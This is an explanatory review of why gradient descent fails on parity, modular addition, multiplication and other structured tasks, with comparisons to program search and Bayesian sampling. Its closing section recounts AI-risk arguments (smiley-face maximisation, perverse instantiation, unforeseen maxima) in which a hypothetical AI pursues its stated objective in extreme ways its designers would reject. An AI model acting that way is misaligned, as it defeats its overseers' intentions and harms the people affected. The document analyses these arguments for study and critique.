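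None of this would help ordinary gradient descent, because the bounds for statistical queries, including the one that Chen and colleagues proved for two hidden layers, don't depend on cryptographic assumptions. If someone found an efficient way to learn those networks, they would be like clean parity, which gradient descent fails to learn but another algorithm can. SGD could then learn them too, but so far the proofs cover only unusual set-ups. Abbe and Sandon use starting weights built to carry out the new algorithm. Goel and colleagues use random starting weights and repeated restarts. Their specially designed network applies the same few weights over and over, so a random start has a reasonable chance of finding weights that do as well as any efficient learning algorithm a short program can describe. They say the constants in their analysis are much too large for practical use.

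## Failures on arithmetic, formal languages and other structured tasks

Neural networks often fail to learn the parity of a whole string, addition modulo q and long multiplication from questions and answers. Cryptographic hardness can't explain these failures, because the tasks involve no secret key and a short procedure solves each one. As with hidden parities, the loss may never fall, the network may memorise its examples, or the objective may not favour the intended rule.

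### Transformers that compute parity

A Transformer represents each input symbol as a vector, a list of numbers. In the attention step of each layer, every position takes a weighted average of the vectors at other positions, with weights that depend on the vectors. A small network then processes each average. Most Transformers also use layer normalisation, which rescales every vector to a standard size.

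Parity is hard to compute from averages, because changing one bit out of n usually moves an average by only about 1/n. Hahn proved in 2020 that two simplified types of Transformer cannot compute parity for strings of every length. Chiang and Cholak built a two-layer Transformer in 2022 that can, but its position labels depend on the length of the string. Later constructions relied on other features that practical models lack, such as attention that picks out a single position. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) gives a construction that avoids these features but has four layers. It uses ordinary attention, needs no layer normalisation, and has position labels that grow at most polynomially with position.

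They also prove that a one-layer Transformer cannot compute parity on long strings. The proof uses average sensitivity, the number of bits whose flipping changes the answer, averaged over all strings. For parity on n bits it is n, since every flip changes the answer. For the majority vote of 101 bits it is only about 8. In a one-layer Transformer, the answer depends on a fixed number of weighted sums of the bits, combined by a fixed formula, however long the string is. Such functions have an average sensitivity of at most √n times a power of log n, which is less than n for long strings.

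With two or more layers, the network can represent parity, and the difficulty is in the training.

### Why these solutions are hard to reach

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, proved that small random changes to the weights greatly change the output of a Transformer that computes parity on long strings. If all the weights move a short distance in a random direction, the mean squared change in the output approaches at least 1 for wide Transformers as the strings get longer, however short the distance. That is at least as large as the mean squared error of a network that ignores the input and always outputs 0, when the correct answers are +1 and −1.

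The fragility comes from amplification. One bit barely changes an average, so the network has to magnify tiny differences, either with large weights or through layer normalisation, which divides by the spread of a vector's entries. Dividing by a spread close to zero magnifies strongly, but a small change in the weights widens the spread and removes most of the amplification.

Hahn and Rofin trained Transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits. Sharpness, their measure of this fragility, rose steadily with length for parity. For majority and two other functions of low sensitivity, it was orders of magnitude lower and barely changed. At 25 bits, sharpness jumped when the loss fell to zero. They discarded runs that did not converge, so these experiments do not measure how often training failed.

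Writing out intermediate results removes the problem. If the network outputs the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on, each step depends only on the previous result and one new bit. With these intermediate outputs, sharpness stayed low even at lengths of around 300.

The theorem is about very long strings and gives no length at which training should fail. Hahn and Rofin also point out that it describes the loss landscape, not the path training takes through it. Plain networks without attention also fail on parity, so fragile attention can only be part of the explanation. The theorem also may not apply to the four-layer construction, because its bounds assume position labels of limited size.

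Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, bound the error of an idealised learner that fits the examples and finds weights at least as small and as flat as those of a Transformer they construct by hand. For parity, their bound grows exponentially with the length of the string if the network answers in one pass, but only linearly if it writes out a chain of intermediate results. A large upper bound does not prove that learning fails, and they assume that training finds flat solutions instead of analysing gradient descent. In the cases they tested, the trained networks were about a hundred times flatter than the construction, which supports the assumption.

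A Transformer trained on long strings to give the parity in one pass fails because its loss stays high. It fails differently when it learns short strings but gets longer ones wrong. No long string appears in the training data, so the objective does not favor true parity over any other rule that agrees with it on short strings. Hahn and Rofin add that even a network very close to a rule that works at every length will fail once the strings are long enough.

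### Adding many numbers modulo q

Parity is the case q = 2 of modular addition, in which the network adds N numbers between 0 and q − 1 and gives the remainder after dividing by q. For example, if q = 10, the numbers 7, 8, 9 and 6 add up to 30, so the answer is 0. The running total reaches or passes a multiple of 10 three times, and each time makes the answer depend less smoothly on the inputs.

*Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus* (Kikuchi, Masuya and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the training loss does not fall with a practical amount of computation unless the training data include easier problems. Researchers have tried two ways to make the problem easier.

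Saxena and colleagues (2025) replaced many of the numbers in the training examples with zeros, which reduces the average number of wraps by about a third. Kikuchi and colleagues object that the test examples contain few zeros, so the network is trained and tested on different kinds of input. When the task is to add 128 numbers, the formula for choosing how many positions to fill selects all 128 in only about one training example in 21.

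Kikuchi and colleagues instead leave the inputs alone and change some of the labels. For a fraction r of the examples, the label is the sum modulo Kq, where K is between 4 and 9. With K = 5, the sum in the example above has the label 30 instead of 0 and does not wrap. If 40 per cent of the labels use the larger modulus, the average number of wraps also falls by about a third.

The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers on a million uniformly random test examples. Both methods place each number x at the angle 2πx/q on a circle, so the correct answer corresponds to the sum of the angles.

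| Numbers added | Modulus | Added zeros, 100,000 examples | Auxiliary modulus, 100,000 examples | Added zeros, 1 million examples | Auxiliary modulus, 1 million examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 97 | 32.2 | 98.9 | 92.6 | 99.9 |
| 32 | 257 | 0.6 | 73.5 | 44.9 | 88.5 |
| 64 | 433 | 0.2 | 29.0 | 11.4 | 53.8 |

Much of the accuracy comes from the circular encoding. When each number is instead a separate symbol, the auxiliary modulus method reaches 12.6 per cent accuracy for 32 numbers modulo 257 after a million examples, and the method with added zeros stays at chance.

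For much larger moduli, Kikuchi and colleagues count an answer as correct if it is within 5 per cent of the modulus, which allows an error of nearly 49,000 when the modulus is 974,269. With that modulus, 128 numbers and a million examples, their method scores 97.0 per cent and the older one 9.5 per cent. A random guess would be close enough about one time in ten, so the older method had learned nothing useful. With ten million examples, the older method reached 93.9 per cent. These figures are from their table of results, but their abstract gives the same scores for 64 numbers and a tenth of the data.

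Both remedies, like the correct chains of thought for parity, need someone who already knows the rule. Computing a label modulo Kq requires the full sum, and in Learning with Errors nobody can compute that sum without the secret weights.

### Multiplication and its middle digits

In long multiplication, each digit of the answer depends on a running sum. For 12 × 34, the lowest position gives 2 × 4 = 8. The next gives 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, so the digit is 0 and 1 carries over. The last gives 1 × 3 = 3, plus the carried 1, which makes 4, and the answer is 408. With four-digit numbers, a middle digit depends on ten or more digit products.

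Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a Transformer with two layers and four attention heads on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers, written with the least significant digit first. When it saw only the problems and answers in training, it got about 1 per cent of whole answers right on both training and new examples, so it had not even memorised the training set. A 12-layer network did no better.

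The loss for each output digit shows that the network learned the two lowest digits and the highest one almost at once, learned the third lowest later, and never learned the other four. Bai and colleagues also changed one input digit at a time and found that the network's middle output digits did not respond to all the input digits that determine their correct values.

Two changes to the training solved the problem. In implicit chain-of-thought training, the network first trains on examples that include the full written working between the problem and the answer. Each later pass through the data removes eight more symbols of the working, until only the problem and the answer remain. The same small network got 100 per cent of new products right without writing out any steps. Its first layer multiplied pairs of digits and stored the products, and its second layer retrieved the ones needed for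 the answer.

The second method adds a loss term that trains the network to predict the running sum at each digit of the answer, without showing it any written working. This raised accuracy to 99 per cent. The running sum is a very informative hint because it determines both the current digit and the next carry. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this hint is specific to multiplication.

They conclude that ordinary training gets stuck in a local optimum that lacks the necessary long-range dependencies. They measured that the loss stops falling, but a flat region or a saddle point would produce much the same loss curve. Like parity, multiplication has a sensitivity that grows in proportion to the length of the input, according to *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025). The middle digits are also remainders of long sums, so another plausible explanation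 is that the gradient carries little information.

Wei (2026) argues in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* that multiplication does not need long-range dependencies. He writes the products of all pairs of bits into a two-dimensional grid. Each step of long multiplication then involves only neighbouring cells, since values move diagonally towards one column and carries move along it. A network with 321 weights learned this local rule in 15 seconds from numbers of two to six bits. Applied repeatedly, it correctly multiplied every tested pair of numbers up to 4,096 bits long, although he tested only 50 pairs at each of the longer lengths.

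The result supports Wei's claim that the difficulty depends on how the problem is laid out. But the layout and the training supply most of the method. The grid already contains the products of the bits, and each training example is a single correct step of the algorithm. Each cell also has an extra input, +1 for even values and −1 for odd ones, that provides the parity the network needs for the carries. Wei therefore shows that a network can learn the steps of multiplication, while Bai and colleagues show that a Transformer trained only on answers did not learn them.

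Wei also tested five other networks on the same grid, including three Transformers. All of them predicted single steps perfectly on training-sized grids but failed on larger ones when they had to apply their own steps repeatedly. Their loss was low, so they had fit the data. The training objective did not cover larger grids, and only the local network's design made its rule apply to them as well.

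### Counting letters with a correct network that is not a minimum

Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning Using Minimum Description Length*, studied the language of strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as ab, aabb and aaabbb. An LSTM can handle strings of any practical length by counting up on each a and down on each b, but LSTMs trained on examples typically make mistakes on long strings. Lan and colleagues constructed a correct network by hand and showed that it is not a minimum of the usual training losses, even with common additions such as penalties on large weights. A better search for a minimum of these losses would therefore not help.

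Suppose that after each a, another a follows with probability one half. The correct network therefore gives a and b equal probability until the first b appears. In a sample of 1,000 strings, the longest run of a's will be about ten letters long. After the tenth a, the next letter in the sample is always b, so a network that predicts b there has a lower training loss than the correct one. The observed frequencies at earlier positions will also differ slightly from one half. Small changes to the correct weights can therefore lower the loss, and gradient descent would move away from the correct network even if it started there.

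The failure comes from the objective, so even a perfect global search for the lowest training loss would not select the correct network. Lan and colleagues replaced the usual loss with minimum description length, which adds the number of bits needed to write down the network to the number needed to encode the data using it. Memorising chance patterns in one sample then adds more bits to the network than it removes from the encoded data, and the correct network becomes an optimum. Gradient descent cannot minimise this objective directly because a count of bits changes in jumps.

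### Decomposition, poor conditioning and flat activations

Besides parity, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues described three other kinds of failure in their 2017 paper, and they found a remedy for each.

Gradient descent can also fail when a network has to learn several parts of a task from a single final label. In one experiment, each input was a group of k images, 28 pixels square, and each image contained one line that sloped up or down. The label was the parity of the slopes. One network scored each image and a second combined the scores. Trained on the final label alone, the two networks learned the task for one or two images but made no progress with three, even after 20,000 steps. When the first network also received the correct slope of each image, 2,500 steps were enough. The loss stays high for the same reason as in parity, and the extra labels remove the difficulty much as correct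 intermediate steps do in multiplication.

Poor conditioning is different, because the gradient points in a useful direction and progress is just very slow. The loss surface resembles a long, narrow valley. The step size has to be small enough for the steep sides, so movement along the valley floor takes a very long time. In their example, the network receives 100 values along a curve made of straight pieces and has to report where the slope changes and by how much. The exact answer at each point t is

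f(t − 1) − 2f(t) + f(t + 1)

For the values 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, this gives 0, −1, 0, which shows the slope falling by 1 at the third value. A single layer of 100 × 100 weights can represent this, and its loss has no false minima. But for a curve of n points, the number of steps gradient descent needs grows at least as fast as n^3.5.

A convolutional layer, which applies the same three weights at every point, lowers the number of steps to about n³. Transforming its inputs so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance makes the number of steps independent of n. A deeper and wider network trained in the usual way still blurred the corners of the curve after 50,000 steps. Hahn and Rofin used AdamW, as did Kikuchi and colleagues. Adaptive methods like this set a separate step size for each weight, which would probably solve only part of the problem, because the slow directions come from correlations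 between neighbouring values.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tried to learn a staircase function of a weighted sum of the inputs, with 55 steps. The function is constant between jumps, so a small change in the weights does not change the output, and the gradient is exactly zero. Training with a smooth approximation of the staircase was slow and sometimes failed. A different update rule solved the problem efficiently. It also makes small changes based on local information but does not follow the gradient, so the failure in this case is a weakness of gradients rather than of local search in general. The rule has a convergence guarantee for a single layer, and deeper networks were left to future work.

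### XOR and a misleading shortcut

A simple feature that predicts the label can help a network find a harder one, as in the staircase functions, but it can also stop the network from learning the harder one. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, studied random inputs of d values, each +1 or −1, whose label is the XOR (parity) of the first two. A third value usually agrees with the label but disagrees in a fraction λ of the examples.

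Without the shortcut, SGD on a ReLU network with one hidden layer learns the XOR from only slightly more than d examples. With the shortcut, the weights on the third value grow exponentially fast. Once these weights classify most examples correctly by a wide margin, those examples produce little gradient, so the weights for the XOR hardly grow. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that after as many examples as would be enough to learn the XOR alone, the network is nearly always right when the shortcut holds and nearly always wrong when it does not. Its accuracy is therefore about 50 per cent on inputs where the third value is random.

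The proof requires λ to shrink towards zero as d grows. The paper gives preliminary evidence that if λ stays constant, the network eventually learns the XOR as well. Some hidden units then compute the XOR, while others continue to use the shortcut.

This failure comes partly from the objective and partly from the search. If the shortcut always held, both rules would have the same loss. When it fails on one example in a hundred, the XOR has the lower population loss, but only those rare examples push the network away from the shortcut. A global search for the lowest population loss would select the XOR straight away, while SGD finds the shortcut first and may run out of training time before it learns the XOR.

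### What more scale, data and supervision changed

| Task | What went wrong | What helped | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of a whole string, in one pass | Loss stays high on long strings | Writing out the running parity | Long strings without written steps |
| Parity on strings longer than those in training | Objective does not determine the rule | Writing out the running parity, in part | Reliable answers at any length |
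| Modular addition | Loss stays high | Easier examples, an auxiliary modulus, more data | Exact answers for many numbers and large moduli |
| Four-digit multiplication from answers alone | Loss stays high on the middle digits | Gradually removed working, or predicting running sums | Finding the steps without such help |
| Equal numbers of a's and b's | Correct network is not a minimum of the loss | Minimum description length | Training on the usual losses |
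| Parity of several image labels | Loss stays high | A label for each image | Three or more images with only a final label |
| Describing a curve | Loss falls very slowly | Convolution and rescaled inputs | Problems where nobody knows a suitable design |
| Staircase function | Gradient is zero | An update rule that does not follow the gradient | Guarantees for deeper networks |
| XOR with a shortcut | Low loss, but wrong when the shortcut fails | More examples that contradict the shortcut | Shortcuts that almost always hold |

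Increasing network size alone helped least. Adding layers did not help with multiplication, and a bigger network did not describe the curve accurately. Bai and colleagues cite a 2023 result in which a language model with two billion weights, fine-tuned on multiplication, levelled off at 95 per cent accuracy. They present this as evidence that scaling is not enough, but 95 per cent is far better than 1 per cent, so size may help when combined with earlier training on other data.

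With ten times as many training examples, the older method's accuracy on the approximate test of modular addition rose from chance to above 90 per cent. Better training methods can also extend what a network learns without showing it the intermediate steps. Wei reports that Qiu and colleagues raised accuracy on multiplying two five-digit numbers from 0 to 99.9 per cent by combining techniques such as reversing the order of the output digits, adding layers, starting with shorter problems and balancing the training examples. The network did not have to handle numbers longer than those it had trained on.

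## Gradient descent compared with search over whole programs

A few lines of code solve nearly every task in the previous section. A search over programs, rather than over a network's weights, would therefore eventually find a solution, and we can calculate how many examples and how much computation it would need.

### The cost of trying every program

The simplest search lists every string of symbols in order of length, runs each valid program on the examples, and returns the first one that gets every label right. Suppose the language has A symbols and the shortest correct program has L of them. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of the returned program on new inputs is then at most

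(L ln A + ln(2L²/δ)) / m

where m is the number of examples. Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, prove this standard bound as the starting point for an experiment. The argument is the same count that showed how many examples determine a parity. Here there are A^L candidates of length L, and one with an error above ε fits m random examples with probability below e^(−εm). The second term covers the fact that the learner does not know L in advance.

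For a program of length 20 written in an alphabet of 10 symbols, about 1,150 examples guarantee an error below 5 per cent with 99 per cent probability. But there are 10²⁰ strings of that length, and a computer that tested a billion per second would need about 3,000 years to test them all. Each additional symbol in the program adds roughly 50 examples and multiplies the running time by ten.

Each step of gradient descent takes little compute, but learning can require many examples. Singhal and colleagues prove a lower bound for a simplified SGD that updates one weight at a time and rounds each example's gradient to b bits. To learn every parity of k out of n bits, this algorithm needs at least on the order of √N/2ᵇ fresh examples, where N is the number of subsets of size k. For ten bits out of 100, √N is about 4 million, so 8-bit gradients need at least about 16,000 examples, ignoring constants.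 With 24-bit gradients, the bound falls below one example. The theorem therefore shows how the number of examples needed grows with N, but it can't by itself explain failures in ordinary training at this size.

### The ideal version that no computer can run

Ray Solomonoff proposed an ideal form of this search in the 1960s. Solomonoff induction predicts what comes next by combining every program that reproduces the data so far, halving a program's weight for each additional bit of length. Its total loss on any sequence exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a constant, which depends on that predictor's length and not on the data.

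No computer can carry out this method exactly. Some programs run forever without producing anything, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can identify them in every case. A program that has already run for a year might still reproduce the data later, and it would then have to count toward the prediction. A practical search sets a time limit and discards programs that exceed it, as Singhal and colleagues do. This makes the search computable, but the number of candidates still grows exponentially with program length.

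### A language model that proposes programs

Most strings are useless as programs, so a search that tried promising ones first could be much faster. Singhal and colleagues used a language model to suggest promising programs. They gave the model 100 labelled examples and asked for a short Python function that fits the labels. They did this up to five times, ran each distinct valid program on another 100 examples, and kept the one with the fewest errors. They did not give the model the results of this check or change its weights. They then measured the chosen program's accuracy on a further 10,000 examples.

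The 13 tasks all have yes-or-no answers and inputs of 100 symbols. Four ask for the parity of all the bits, of the first half, or of three or ten randomly chosen bits. Two ask whether a short pattern occurs anywhere in the string, one asks whether the string is a palindrome, and another asks whether its brackets match. Two concern prime numbers of 100 digits. The cellular automaton task replaces each bit with a simple function of itself and its two neighbours, then takes the parity of the result. The graph task depends on how many separate pieces a graph has. The last task is the parity of the output of SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function that scrambles its input into 256 bits.

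Singhal and colleagues also trained three language-model designs, with one to two billion weights, from random starting values on the same 200 examples. The table gives the best result of the three for each task. It also includes OpenAI's GPT-5, used in three ways: predicting labels directly, writing programs without running any code, and writing programs with tools that let it run code. All figures are percentages of correct answers, and guessing scores about 50.

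| Task | Trained from scratch | GPT-5 labels, with tools | GPT-5 programs, no tools | GPT-5 programs, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of all bits | 52.2 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Parity of the first half | 50.6 | 88 | 51.1 | 100 |
| Parity of 3 random bits | 54.3 | 75 | 50.1 | 100 |
| Parity of 10 random bits | 51.3 | 79 | 50.4 | 100 |
| First pattern | 51.5 | 51 | 78.4 | 100 |
| Second pattern | 55.1 | 51 | 64.7 | 100 |
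| Palindrome | 51.6 | 91 | 50.0 | 100 |
| Matching brackets | 51.5 | 59 | 79.9 | 100 |
| Cellular automaton parity | 50.2 | 46 | 50.2 | 100 |
| Prime number | 58.8 | 62 | 52.9 | 100 |
| Number plus 47 is prime | 56.0 | 56 | 64.0 | 80.6 |
| Pieces of a graph | 54.7 | 51 | 51.0 | 96.9 |
| SHA-256 parity | 51.0 | 46 | 50.2 | 50.1 |

Ordinary training still failed on 100-symbol inputs when given more data. A Transformer with 24 layers and about 75 million weights fitted 100,000 examples almost perfectly, but on new inputs it scored 50.7 per cent on the ten-bit parity, 50.4 on the cellular automaton and 59.9 on primes. With 20-bit inputs, it learned the cellular automaton to 99.9 per cent accuracy, but its training set covered about a tenth of all possible strings. It still scored only 53.9 per cent on the ten-bit parity at that length.

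The programs also worked on longer inputs. When all the examples were ten symbols long, the trained networks' accuracy fell to chance as the test strings grew towards 100 symbols. For the patterns and the three-bit parity, GPT-5 wrote programs that did not depend on the input's length.

### What the language model's knowledge contributes

The bound for enumeration does not explain why 200 examples were enough. A compact Python program for the ten-bit parity has roughly 100 characters, and at that length the bound guarantees 94.7 per cent accuracy from 10,000 examples but nothing from 200. There are more than 10²⁰⁰ strings of 100 characters, and an enormous number of them would fit 200 labels by chance.

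A search guided by the language model tries far fewer programs. If a fraction p of the model's proposals are good, the search needs about 1/p attempts, times a small factor to make success likely. If p is about 45 per cent, five attempts include at least one good program 95 per cent of the time. The search then uses the second set of 100 examples to choose among only five candidates. A program with an error of 10 per cent would get all 100 right about once in 38,000 tries, so a perfect score is strong evidence that a program is accurate, even though the model's proposals are not guaranteed to be correct.

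For primes, most of the information came from GPT-5's training. In one recorded run on 100 examples, it tried rules about the last digit and the sum of the digits, then remainders, and then the Miller–Rabin test, a standard algorithm for recognising primes, which matched every label. A hundred labels can confirm that rule but are far too few to single it out from all possible programs. The version with 47 added tests how much depends on familiarity. The program is hardly any longer, but accuracy fell to 80.6 per cent, and averaged 82.5 per cent over five wordings of the prompt. Singhal and colleagues take this score as a sign that the model often finds structure it can transfer. The drop also suggests that the model becomes much less likely to propose the right rule when that rule is slightly unusual.

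Prior knowledge alone can't explain GPT-5's success with tools on parities of random bits. There are 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to choose ten bits out of 100, and nothing in its training data would identify which ten Singhal and colleagues drew. Without tools, GPT-5 scored 50.4 per cent on this task. With tools, it must have computed the subset from the examples, presumably by solving linear equations, a method it knew from training. On average, only about two subsets fit 100 random examples of 100 bits.

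"Five proposals" is a misleading measure of how much the model searched, because each call could last up to 20 minutes, and with tools the model could test and reject many ideas before submitting one. Without tools, it performed near chance on eight of the 13 tasks. Singhal and colleagues attribute much of the gain to this programmatic search. The experiment is therefore better evidence for using a model that writes and runs code than for sampling from a language model's prior alone.

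### Is the comparison fair?

The comparison between learning algorithms is uneven because the networks trained from scratch had only 200 examples, while GPT-5 had been trained on a vast amount of text, much of it about exactly these problems. Theory predicts some of the networks' failures with 200 examples, since SGD is usually estimated to need on the order of 10,000 to learn a three-bit parity of 100 bits. The runs with 100,000 examples covered only the ten-bit parity, the cellular automaton and primes. None of the networks had a curriculum or intermediate results, which earlier work shows can make such tasks learnable.

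Singhal and colleagues also fine-tuned pretrained models with one to two billion weights. These models stayed near chance on the parities, even though their settings were chosen by test accuracy, which inflates the result. They were still far smaller than GPT-5, so a more informative control used two existing systems in which GPT-5, with the same tools, builds and trains ordinary machine-learning models. These systems scored near chance on most tasks. Since the knowledge and tools were the same, the gain came from searching for a rule that could be written as code.

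The proposed programs lose their advantage when the data follow no short rule. On five ordinary tabular data sets, including one on income and one on mushrooms, they were at most two percentage points behind the best standard method, and they were ahead on one data set.

### Why SHA-256 defeated both

A short Python program can compute the parity of a SHA-256 output, because the standard library includes the hash function. All methods scored at chance on this task. Singhal and colleagues list 54 per cent, from a direct-prediction model, as the best result, but with only 100 test inputs that is well within what guessing could produce.

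Changing one input bit changes the hash output unpredictably, so a program that is nearly right does no better than one that is completely wrong. Gradient descent therefore has no slope to follow, and the language model has no information that favors one program over another. Enumeration does not need such information and would eventually find the program, but only after an infeasible number of attempts.

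Unlike the cryptographic functions that no efficient algorithm is believed to learn, SHA-256 has no secret key. If GPT-5 had tried well-known hash functions, the second set of examples would have confirmed the right one immediately. If the function had contained a random 128-bit key, knowing its design would not have helped.

### A trained network can run a search that training cannot

GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with gradient methods, finds a hidden parity of ten bits from 100 examples, although gradient descent on those examples does not. This doesn't contradict the lower bounds, which concern training on averages. When the examples are part of a network's input, the network receives each one whole and can copy them into a program that adds them together.

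That works only if the network knows a suitable procedure, which it can learn by gradient descent from other data, such as textbooks and worked solutions that show every step. We can therefore infer little from a lower bound for one target and one source of examples about what a model can do after training on much other material. In this experiment, the network directed the search, which ran on an ordinary computer.

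Goel and colleagues asked whether a network could acquire a learning algorithm without anyone supplying it. They argue that a program that predicts a parity has to list the relevant bits, so it gets longer as their number grows, whereas a program that finds the parity by Gaussian elimination has the same length for any subset and any number of bits. Searching through short learning algorithms therefore multiplies the computation by a factor that may be enormous but does not grow with the size of the problem.

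Their network has two parts:

1. The first layer is a memory that SGD fills with the labelled examples, one row for each, much as in Abbe and Sandon's emulation.
2. The rest is a small block of weights that reads a 3 × 3 patch of a grid. The network applies this block at every position, many times in succession. With suitable weights, each application carries out one step of a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer, which works on the stored examples and the new input.

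The weights of the block are random, and SGD never changes them. If the algorithm needs a machine with s states, a random start picks suitable weights with probability at least s^(−cs²), for some constant c. Even if c were 1, this bound would be one in 10¹⁰⁰ for ten states. The bound doesn't depend on the size of the data, so restarting until a good network turns up, and checking each one on held-out examples, counts as polynomial time.

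The construction works because it contains a global search over short learning algorithms. SGD only stores the examples, and trial and error over starting weights finds the algorithm. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their use of gradients is far from making local progress on an objective, and suggest that exhaustive search may be unavoidable for problems of this type.

They also describe how a network might keep what it finds. Choosing weights that do well across many learning problems, instead of one, would give an algorithm that works on new problems of the same sort. They cite experiments by Garg and colleagues (2022) in which Transformers trained this way learned to run simple learning algorithms on examples in their input. Gradient descent found the algorithm there, but the problems were much easier than parity.

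### Does SGD choose solutions as a Bayesian learner would?

Many settings of the weights fit a training set, and SGD returns one of them. One hypothesis is that SGD is roughly equivalent to drawing random weights from the distribution used to start training until some fit the examples. This is Bayesian sampling, with the starting distribution as the prior. It is more likely to produce functions that many weight settings compute, and these tend to be simple.

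Chris Mingard and colleagues tested the hypothesis in 2020 by comparing how often SGD arrived at a given function with an estimate of how often Bayesian sampling would. Across several networks and data sets, the probabilities agreed well, with smaller differences depending on training settings such as batch size. This is good evidence for the tasks they used, but networks generalise well on those tasks anyway. The result also depends on the usual random starting weights, since training from all-zero weights would not behave like sampling from any spread-out distribution.

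The agreement between SGD and Bayesian sampling doesn't extend to parity. A network with 100 hidden units can compute a parity over some of 100 bits using 10,200 weights that are 8-bit whole numbers. The weights take up 81,600 bits, so random weights compute the parity with probability at least 2^(−81,600). A function with an error above 1 per cent fits m random examples with probability below 0.99ᵐ. With six million examples, that is far smaller than 2^(−81,600), so nearly all the weight settings that fit the examples have an error below 1 per cent. A Bayesian sampler would therefore learn the parity from six million examples, whereas the rough estimate for SGD was 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

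The sampler is impractical, because drawing weights until some fit could take 2^81,600 attempts. But the calculation shows that SGD can miss solutions that make up most of those that fit. Whether this matters for language models depends on how much of what they learn resembles parity. If some of it does, they have probably learned workable procedures with intermediate steps rather than the best available ones. Treating SGD as a sampler may still be a reasonable approximation near a single solution, or for behaviour that training builds up gradually.

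### Is deep learning a search for programs?

Many researchers who study the internal workings of networks now make the stronger claim that deep learning succeeds because training finds simple programs made of reusable parts. On this view, training resembles Solomonoff induction, but it builds programs step by step instead of listing them.

The best evidence comes from networks whose internal workings researchers have analysed. A small Transformer trained to add two numbers modulo 113 on 30 per cent of the possible pairs first memorises those pairs and gets new ones wrong. After much more training, it suddenly gets nearly all the new pairs right. By then it represents each number as an angle and adds the angles using trigonometric identities, a procedure researchers can read from its weights. In an image classifier, a unit that responds to dogs' heads takes its input from units that respond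 to eyes, snouts, fur and tongues.

Some programmers object to contrasting "program synthesis" with enumeration, because program synthesis is already the name of a field that searches for programs automatically, and trying every program is one of its standard techniques. Others find it empty to call training a search for programs, because any computable function is a program. Defenders reply that they mean training prefers short solutions with reusable parts, which could be false. A critic can answer that this preference is unsurprising. One would expect networks to resemble organisms or programs produced by artificial evolution, with many reusable parts and a lot of odd dependencies between them, and to find fairly simple solutions but not the simplest.

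The results on parity and on the tasks of Singhal and colleagues support this more modest expectation. With 100,000 examples of ten-bit parity, the Transformer reached almost perfect training accuracy, but the solution it learned was useless on new inputs. A program of about 100 characters would have fit the training examples just as well, and a learner with a strong general preference for short programs would have chosen it. In the modular addition example, weight decay, which penalises large weights rather than long programs, pushed the network towards the simpler solution.

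There is also no agreed definition of which program a network's weights contain. Weights that carry out one procedure can change smoothly into weights that carry out another, with no point that marks the switch. Proponents of the view suggest that training can reach a program when a path of simpler programs leads to it, each with a lower loss than the one before. This would fit the results on staircase functions, and parity would be the case where no such path exists. Until someone defines when two programs are close in weight space, the suggestion can't predict which other programs training can't reach.

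## Does a weaker optimizer weaken the argument from extreme solutions?

One classic argument about the risks of advanced AI is that people would hate the result of a search that returns the best, or nearly the best, solution to a stated objective. Gradient descent often fails to find such a solution. How much this matters depends on what the search must do for the argument to hold, and the argument's sources differ on that.

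### The argument and its premises

Bill Hibbard proposed giving AIs the goal of making humans smile, which they could learn from pictures of smiling people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI alignment, answered that an AI with this goal would fill all the space it could reach with tiny molecular smiley faces. *Edge instantiation* recounts the exchange and generalizes the reply into a hypothesis that, for most objectives people might write down or teach, the highest-scoring solution lies at an edge of the space of possible solutions and looks weird and extreme to them.

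Suppose an AI has 1,000 kilograms of material and scores one point per smiling face. It can make 1,000 faces at a kilogram each, or a billion at a milligram each. Each face scores the same whatever its size, so maximising the score makes the faces as small as possible. Stuart Russell makes the more general point that optimising some features of a solution tends to drive the unconstrained ones to extremes.

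Nick Bostrom calls this kind of failure perverse instantiation in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The entry *Perverse instantiation* defines it as an AI satisfying its goals in ways that go against its programmers' intentions. In one of Bostrom's examples, the AI makes people smile by acting on their facial muscles. According to the chapter summary *Superintelligence 12*, he argues that such an intelligent system would know what people meant, but its goal would still be to produce smiles.

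The argument has three premises:

1. **Objective.** A powerful system optimises a stated objective that leaves out part of what its designers want.
2. **Search.** It searches a very large space of options and finds the best one, or one close to it.
3. **Extremes.** The best option by that objective is an extreme that the designers would reject.

The objective premise depends on the orthogonality thesis, which here means that a capable optimiser does not automatically favour what people meant. It also depends on human values being complicated. If they were simple enough to write down in full, the highest-scoring option would be what people wanted.

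*Natural optima occur in the middle* (Cook, 2015) also questions the extremes premise. It suggests that when the best value lies at an extreme point, an unrealistic feature of the model may be the cause. If very small faces counted for less, the best size would lie somewhere in the middle. A reader of Cook's post replied that optima may seem to occur in the middle because people rarely think of a problem with an obvious optimum at the boundary as an optimisation problem. Cook's explanation is also compatible with the argument from extreme solutions, since an unrealistic model leaves something out. The argument concerns a system that acts on an absurd optimum before anyone notices it and corrects the model.

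### Where the sources assume a global search

*Unforeseen maximum* states the search premise most explicitly. A programmer picks a formal criterion U, considers some options, and finds that the one with the highest U is also good by the programmer's own standard V. The AI searches a wider set, which includes an option the programmer never considered that scores higher on U and much lower on V.

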